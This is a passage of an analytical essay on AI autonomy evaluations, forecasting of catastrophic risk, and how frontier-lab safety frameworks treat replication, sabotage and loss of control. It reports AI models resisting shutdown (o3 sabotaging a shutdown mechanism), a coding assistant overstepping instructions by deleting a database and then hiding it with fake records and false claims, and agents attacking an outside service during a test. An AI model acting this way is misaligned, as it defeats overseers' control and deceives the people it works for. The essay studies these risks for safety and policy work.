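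The participants looked for events before 2031 that would change their minds. One candidate was an autonomy finding, in which METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude that leading models can plan their own replication effectively, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. The table adds weights calculated from the forecasts. Blake and Yael are pseudonyms for a skeptic and a worried participant whose disagreement was typical of the two groups.

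| | Chance of the finding | Chance of catastrophe, before | After the finding | If it never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median skeptic | 1% | 0.10% | 1.00% (+1.0) | 0.10% (0) |
| Median worried participant | 25% | 25% | 25% (0) | 22.78% (−0.05) |
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% (+0.04) | 0.196% (−0.01) |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% (+0.17) | 19.4% (−0.09) |

Blake's and Yael's figures each fit together as one person's beliefs would, but the worried group's don't, because the medians in a row can come from different people.

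The finding would have multiplied the median skeptic's estimate of the risk by ten. Two separate events in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would have raised that estimate to 1.3%, so an ability shown in a test would have alarmed skeptics nearly as much as deaths. But they gave the finding only a 1% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing. Some worried participants would have taken the finding as bad news because it meant dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others would have been relieved that evaluators had caught the ability in time, or thought the two effects might cancel out.

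Even so, no other question did as much to bring the two sides together, and it was the most unifying one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a worried participant. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair. Most of that would come from the worried side becoming less worried if the finding never came, so here too most of the question's value was rule-out value. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* points out that when people disagree this much, probably no single question can do a lot better, or they would already disagree less.

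These weights for the absence of autonomy are tiny compared with −1.85, mainly because the invented test covers one model and one pathway, while the forecasters were considering every way AI might cause a catastrophe before 2100. If leading models still fail in 2030, people will have 70 more years to build better ones. A model's failure can therefore rule out danger from that model for now, but it can't do much to rule out danger from AI in general.

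The weights are also unstable. FRI asked almost the same question twice, giving participants about ten minutes to answer one version and about an hour for the other. The worried group's median without the finding was 12% in the quick version and 22.78% in the longer one. FRI calculated both figures from participants' other answers. With 11 people in a group, either figure could be far from what worried experts in general believe.

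Most developments since 2023 point towards the finding. Air and colleagues' agents copied a language model onto other machines, and an attacker whom Anthropic caught had automated the opening of verified accounts. The case is weakest on avoiding deactivation, because OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute both ended their July 2026 incidents by stopping their own runs. The question is also least clear on this point. Avoiding deactivation could mean renting servers from several companies, so that other copies take over when one company closes an account, or hiding inside secured private data centers, which is much harder. On the easier reading, the skeptics' 1% chance of a finding by the end of 2030 now looks far too low.

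If the finding does come, the two sides may agree about what to do even if their estimates of the risk still differ by a factor of 25. One participant thought a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response. The cost rule supports this, since both figures are far above the threshold for any reasonably priced safeguard.

### The weight of direct evidence about misuse

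The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later asked the same kind of question about biological misuse. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 top forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about a similar outbreak before and after the participants learned the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices.

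| Finding | Median risk in 2028 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 0.3% → 1.5% | +0.70 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 0.3% → 1.25% | +0.62 |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.3% → 0.4% | +0.13 |
| Laboratory trial finds no significant benefit from AI (the actual result) | 0.3% → 0.2% | −0.18 |
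| A repeat of the trial finds a fivefold benefit (hypothetical) | 0.3% → 0.7% | +0.37 |

The first three rows are the experts' medians, and the last two come from Parry and colleagues' mixed panel. The weights apply to whether an outbreak happens, not whether one is feasible. Parry and colleagues also counted laboratory accidents as human-caused. AI advice to novices has little to do with such accidents, so the mixed panel's weights probably understate how much the trial bears on deliberate misuse.

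A good score on a troubleshooting test changed the first panel's forecasts more than a fivefold improvement in actual laboratory work changed the second's. The improvement in laboratory work should probably have had the larger effect, since the trial measures what novices can do with their hands. But the panels were different, and the second had just learned that the AI models of mid-2025 helped much less than its members had predicted. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and 5.2% did. Virologists had predicted 40% and superforecasters 16%.

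Most of the first panel thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. By the first panel's estimates, the risk should then have been 1.5%. Yet Parry and colleagues' panel, which answered no earlier than August 2025, still put it at 0.3%. Perhaps its members didn't know about o3's result, or expected safeguards to offset the added risk. They may also have disagreed with the first panel. But the gap is still a good reason to distrust weights that people state before an event and nobody checks afterwards.

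Neither superforecasters nor domain experts have a clearly better record on broader questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from 2022 that had resolved by mid-2025. People also disagree widely about what the results of evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research imply, which is why METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) surveyed 8 experts and 10 superforecasters.

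### Indicators tied to a tolerated risk

Risk managers in other industries use *key risk indicators*, measurable proxies for a risk that trigger action at a set level. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes them for AI and pairs each one with a *key control indicator*, which measures how well the safeguards work. A developer first states how much risk it will tolerate, then uses a model of the risk to derive thresholds for both indicators. The higher the risk indicator, the better the safeguards must perform.

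Suppose a developer will tolerate an unprotected pathway with a 5% chance of being feasible. Replication with model X has a 27.5% chance, so safeguards must remove at least 1 − 5/27.5, or 82%, of the expected harm. Misuse with model Y has a 21.6% chance, so safeguards must remove at least 77%. The two sets of safeguards must be about equally strong, but the first has to restrain the model and the second its users. A control indicator for model X might be the share of staged escape attempts that monitors catch, and for model Y the share of dangerous requests that get past the filters.

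The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds more loosely, as points at which a model needs deeper inspection and in some cases stronger safeguards. When the threat is misuse, an autonomy score is a better reason for deeper inspection than for stronger safeguards, since a pass raises the estimate only from 10% to 17.5%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* sets two thresholds for each risk, a yellow line for early warning and a red line at which development or deployment must stop. It also assesses seven risks separately, which shows differences that an average would hide. None of the models tested in 2025 reached the yellow line for cyberattack, but several reached it for self-replication, and the researchers could not rule out that most had reached it for biological and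 chemical risks.

An indicator also needs a stated threshold, because without one no score can oblige a company to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes a company that promised to measure its models' accuracy on biology benchmarks but never stated what accuracy would be worrying.

A more direct approach is to limit the risk itself. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Such rules are more principled than limits on ability, but a test doesn't directly measure the chance of a cyberattack. To estimate that risk from a test score, a developer needs likelihood ratios or something like them, and most published tests don't provide any.

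*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that most developers still use levels of ability as a proxy for likelihood and severity. Many also look at marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with a baseline, but they choose different baselines. The choice affects *L* in the cost rule. Safeguards on a new model look very valuable if the baseline is a world without AI. If the baseline includes a freely available model that already gives criminals the same help, the safeguards prevent little harm, and the threshold for using them rises.

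A further weakness of any indicator that calls for action only above a set level is that a lower score works in practice as a clearance. Clearing a model on its autonomy score is reasonable for rogue replication at a 5% threshold if the test misses fewer than a third of capable models. For misuse, it would leave a 5.8% risk with no safeguards. Each indicator should therefore come with a separate estimate, for each threat it covers, of how many dangerous models would score below its level.

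Uuk and colleagues argue against holding every kind of risk to the same standard of evidence. Loss of control has a complicated causal structure, so it may always look less well supported than simpler risks, even when it is as dangerous. They also note that autonomous replication and persuasion matter for both misuse and loss of control, so testing them helps assess both threats. Each threat still needs its own threshold, because a replication result that is enough to clear a model for one can fall far short for the other.

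## How AI safety frameworks have used autonomy

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. The companies have to decide how much weight to give an autonomy result, though they don't calculate likelihood ratios. They choose which threats a high score counts as evidence of, and whether it requires them to add safeguards or only to run more tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all changed these decisions since they published their first frameworks in 2023 and 2024.

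### Anthropic turns a trigger into a checkpoint

Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, early signs of autonomous replication were one reason to place a model at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). If a model passed at least half of a set of tasks related to replication, Anthropic had to apply the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic (2024) replaced this rule with a checkpoint. A model reaches it if it can do, by itself, a wide range of software tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours. Anthropic saw such tasks as possible precursors of automated AI research, and of systems that earn money and spend it on running copies of themselves. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test whether it could automate AI research, but new safeguards would not follow automatically. Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by then.

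Anthropic explains the change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). It had chosen replication because it wanted some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, but it later concluded that replication abilities at the level it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3.

In an online discussion of the 2024 policy, one critic objected that Anthropic had changed the trigger for ASL-3 safeguards from a worrying ability to a potentially catastrophic one. Under the old rule, a model would have needed the safeguards once it showed precursors of replication, but now it could go without them until it was close to automating AI research. The critic also complained that Anthropic no longer fixed its tests in advance, but withdrew this complaint after another participant pointed out that the old policy hadn't fully specified the tests either. The critic still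 thought the promise was weaker, because an opaque internal process would now trigger the safeguards instead of a test score.

Anthropic's change was a reasonable reading of the evidence. A model could pass half of the precursor tasks and still be far from supporting itself, so reaching that mark was a better reason to run more tests than to add safeguards. ASL-3 was also an odd match for the threat, because its filters against weapons advice would not hinder a model that tried to copy itself out, though its security against theft would.

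The critic was right about the promise, though, because an outsider can check a pass rate much more easily than a judgement by executives. But even the old rule was looser in practice than it looked. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges, in its history of the policy, that it once replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy. It considered the new tasks a stronger test of the same ability.

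If a model fell short of the checkpoint, Anthropic would also conclude that it couldn't automate AI research, without testing for that directly. This reasoning is sound as long as few capable models fail the test, since a system that can't do an afternoon's programming can hardly replace a researcher.

Anthropic did not rule out weapons risks in this way. Its 2024 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns how much a model helps people with a basic technical background. Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023. It assumed that they had funding and up to a year, but no specialized expertise at the start. The model only has to supply the knowledge, so Claude Opus 4 could come under ASL-3 in May 2025 while it was still weak at programming autonomously.

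The checkpoint helped clear models for about a year. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was already well inside the range of 2 to 8 hours. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it was now examining the danger directly instead of relying on the checkpoint to rule it out.

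### Sabotage in place of replication

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.1, from April, has four thresholds, none of which mentions replication. Two depend on how much the model helps people make chemical or biological weapons. One of these covers people with basic technical training who want to make known kinds of weapon. The other covers stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, that want to make something far deadlier than COVID-19.

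Anthropic revised the second of these in version 3.3, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by July. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the revised threshold as requiring a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. The model would have to replace the specialists' expertise, but a person could still direct every step, even though replacing specialists sounds more like the work of an agent than assisting a team does.

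Anthropic includes autonomy in its threshold for "high-stakes sabotage". The threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Anthropic mainly has in mind models used inside AI companies, which might tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. Access matters as much as ability here, because a model with the same skills and no access would not reach the threshold. Access mattered as much in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, where the agents ran on chips that the company was paying for.

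Anthropic gives no measurement for "moderate", so a task horizon cannot establish whether a model has reached it. The company allows that an early argument for a model's safety may rest mostly on what the model cannot do. Low autonomy can therefore support that argument, but only while evaluators can show it.

Anthropic's commitments also differ between thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that at the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the company commits to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its competitors do. At the sabotage threshold, it commits to describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring. It also recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its systems won't commit such sabotage, a standard Anthropic expects to meet but doesn't guarantee. The commitment is therefore weaker for the threat that depends more on autonomy.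 Part of the reason may be that companies know how to build a filter for weapons advice, but nobody has an equally well-tried protection against a model that can deceive its testers.

### OpenAI splits autonomy into three

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) came close to stating outright that autonomy helps misuse but is necessary for a model to escape. It wrote that autonomy "enables actors to run scaled misuse" that adapts to changes and evades attempts to shut it down. Autonomy was also "a prerequisite for self-exfiltration, self-improvement, and resource acquisition". (Self-exfiltration means a model copying its own weights out of the company's control.)

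However, OpenAI described a narrow kind of misuse. A campaign that adapts by itself and resists shutdown is close to the deliberate release of a self-sustaining agent, a kind of misuse that requires autonomy. OpenAI put advice to someone making a weapon in a separate category, which it graded mostly by how much the model helped people with different amounts of training.

OpenAI rated autonomy on four levels:

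| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when told to |
| Medium | Chain varied actions together and acquire resources, such as a rented server, or do well-specified coding tasks |
| High | Do open-ended machine learning work that would be a significant step towards improving itself |
| Critical | Survive profitably and replicate with minimal instruction, or copy itself out past current security, or do AI research with no human help |

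OpenAI would not release a model that was still at High after safeguards were applied, and it would stop developing one that was still at Critical. An autonomy result could therefore stop a project without any evidence about weapons or hacking. Neither Anthropic nor Google has given autonomy as much weight.

OpenAI also let a rise in any one category trigger its commitments, rather than averaging across categories, because abilities in different fields don't necessarily improve at the same rate. But its autonomy category combined quite different abilities. A model that automated AI research and a model that ran a profitable business on rented servers would both have been rated Critical, although the first might need OpenAI's computers for everything it did.

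OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) made self-improvement a tracked category, with thresholds and required safeguards, but moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication down to research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. To track an ability, OpenAI requires that the resulting harm be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that its accounts of how long-range autonomy and autonomous replication could lead to severe harm were not mature enough to justify tracking them.

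TheZvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that the threats were distinct but strongly disliked the demotion of autonomy. He argued that autonomy was advancing quickly and that RepliBench, released that week, gave evidence that models were close to being able to replicate themselves. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the research categories and raised the concern that models might undermine their safeguards in ways that are hard to notice.

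OpenAI's treatment of long-range autonomy is easier to defend than its treatment of replication. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a whole dangerous plan, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. If a model with this ability is also rated High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI proposes requiring a report on safeguards against the model itself. Counting autonomy only in combination with a dangerous skill is sensible for threats that need both, and it avoids raising an alarm over an agent that can work on spreadsheets for a week.

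The asymmetry is even clearer in the framework's lists of acceptable safety arguments. OpenAI can argue that a misaligned model won't cause harm by itself because it isn't capable of acting autonomously. That argument is not on the list for malicious users, where OpenAI has to show that the model refuses and resists jailbreaks, that monitoring catches abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. So if a model gives excellent advice on making a pathogen but loses track of its task after an hour of independent work, OpenAI can cite this weakness to argue that the model won't cause harm by itself, but still needs one of those safeguards against malicious users.

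OpenAI counts a model in its replication category only if it could cause severe harm by surviving, spreading and resisting shutdown without using abilities from the tracked categories. Guan and colleagues' worm, which takes over computers by hacking them, would presumably fall under cybersecurity. This avoids counting one ability twice, but it leaves OpenAI with thresholds for breaking into machines and none for earning an income, replacing a closed account or keeping copies running for months. OpenAI proposes to respond to progress in replication by making it a tracked category, but doesn't say what result would require this.

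In the 2025 version, OpenAI warned that a model with both strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get around sandboxes and monitoring, and so weaken the company's control over every other risk. It therefore required safeguards against misalignment before any large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. The warning proved relevant fifteen months later, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test. It made little practical difference that a test is arguably not a deployment, because tens of thousands of agents were running at once.

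### Google moves autonomy out of misuse

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) classed autonomy under misuse. It defined its autonomy domain as the risk of people misusing models that can act flexibly over long periods and in many fields. The domain's only level described a model that acquires resources by itself and uses them to run and sustain more copies of itself on hardware it rents. The framework listed misaligned AI under future work.

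Classifying this ability as a misuse risk makes sense when someone releases a model deliberately, although a model that sustains its own copies is the standard example of loss of control. Google DeepMind was concerned that such activity could grow without running short of resources and would be hard to contain. The weakness was that the domain covered only deliberate misuse by a person. The same ability would have been just as hard to contain in a model that nobody had told to spread. The wording about rented hardware was also narrow, since the worm that Guan and colleagues built does not rent any.

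Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has no autonomy domain and no level for replication. Evaluators now consider agency for every risk, along with tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding. The misuse levels for weapons and cyberattacks depend on how much more harm people would cause with a model's help than in a world without generative AI. The level for manipulation depends on how far a model can change people's beliefs and behavior.

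Google's framework has a separate section on AI research and misalignment. Its lowest level, for stealth and situational awareness, applies if a model understands its own circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Two higher levels concern AI research. A model reaches one if it substantially speeds up AI progress, and the other if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

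Google treats misuse and misalignment differently, based on whether a person or the model intends the harm. For misuse, it requires safeguards on a model's use only before release outside the company. For misalignment, it also considers risky internal uses, such as building the company's security systems. At the stealth level, Google can accept the risk if the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies needed for misalignment. It rightly makes no such exception for misuse, because someone could steal a well-behaved model's weights and retrain it.

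Google's tests for misuse have to allow for abilities its evaluators missed, because outsiders may put more effort into getting dangerous results from a model than the evaluators did. Google doesn't expect anyone to work harder than it does at using models for AI research, so for that ability it can also check its test results against how much models have sped up its own work.

Choosing stealth over autonomy has a drawback, because a model with a time horizon of a week could stay below Google's level if it is bad at hiding what it does. Poor stealth is reassuring if somebody is watching the model. But nobody was watching OpenAI's agents for most of the July 2026 incident, so they had little need for stealth.

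### The threat that lost its threshold

| Framework | What high autonomy counted towards | What it led to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Replication | ASL-3 safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Automated AI research, replication | More tests, quicker preparation of security |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Sabotage, if the model also has access and people rely on it | A published account of the risk |
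| OpenAI, 2023 | Escape, self-improvement, large-scale misuse | No release at High, no further development at Critical |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Harm by a misaligned model that also has another dangerous skill | Possibly a report on safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Misuse of a model that sustains its own copies | A response plan, with a possible halt |
| Google, April 2026 | Every risk, as one ability among several | Nothing by itself |

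All three companies have reduced what an autonomy result can trigger by itself. This fits the evidence on misuse, and it makes sense more generally now that nearly every leading model passes the older autonomy tests.

The frameworks' record on loss of control is mixed. The companies now focus on what a model might do with the access they give it, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that this danger is nearer than a model supporting itself on money it earns. But in shifting their focus, they have stopped setting thresholds for self-sustaining operation, the ability that is most plausibly part of a threat. If a model clearly failed at this, that would still do more to rule out rogue replication than failure at any other ability.

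The omission matters most when a company publishes a model's weights. Google allows this even for a model that has reached one of its levels, if the benefits outweigh the risks. Monitoring inside Google does not protect against copies that other people run. A company could reasonably set no threshold for models that stay on its own servers and still require a test of self-sustaining operation before publishing a model's weights.

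Regulation may bring loss of control back into the frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models covers it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet specific regulatory obligations, has risk tiers for four dangers: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a text on METR's website, covers the same four. Autonomy is not a separate danger on this list, so a developer using the list has to decide what an autonomy result shows about each danger, which is better than relying on a single autonomy score.

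### Warning levels based on behavior

A different approach is to watch what AI systems do instead of measuring what they could do. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, uses a method that intelligence agencies developed to anticipate attacks. Analysts list the developments that would precede an attack, then look for documented cases of them. The paper's list for AI has seven behaviors: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that the system learned wrongly in training, and gradual drift away from safe behavior.

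They propose a baseline and five warning levels:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No such behavior in research, tests or ordinary use |
| 1 | Only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same behavior |
| 3 | A consistent pattern of incidents, or two or more behaviors together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviors in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that can operate autonomously outside their intended limits |
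| 5 | Controls have failed and harm is spreading, or a system has successfully pursued misaligned aims by itself |

Most of this evidence concerns propensity, which autonomy scores don't measure. In experiments by Palisade Research, for instance, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials to continue its task. Clearer instructions reduced such sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model. The ability to operate autonomously appears only at Levels 4 and 5, and even there a system must demonstrate it through its behavior.

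The levels are hard to apply. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created over 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible. They call the event isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. But they also find deception, self-preservation and scheming in it, and three behaviors in one case suggest Level 4, as do concealment and measurable harm. The incidents of July 2026 are also hard to classify because they began as controlled tests but ended up affecting real organizations. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level the world has reached.

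A test of autonomy would help with such cases. The coding assistant was deceptive, but it had no way to keep running if the people who discovered the deception shut it down. The same behavior would deserve a much higher level in an agent that could rent servers, copy itself to them and keep running after someone closed its account. Developers can also test whether a model can sustain itself before anyone outside the company uses it, whereas Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale.
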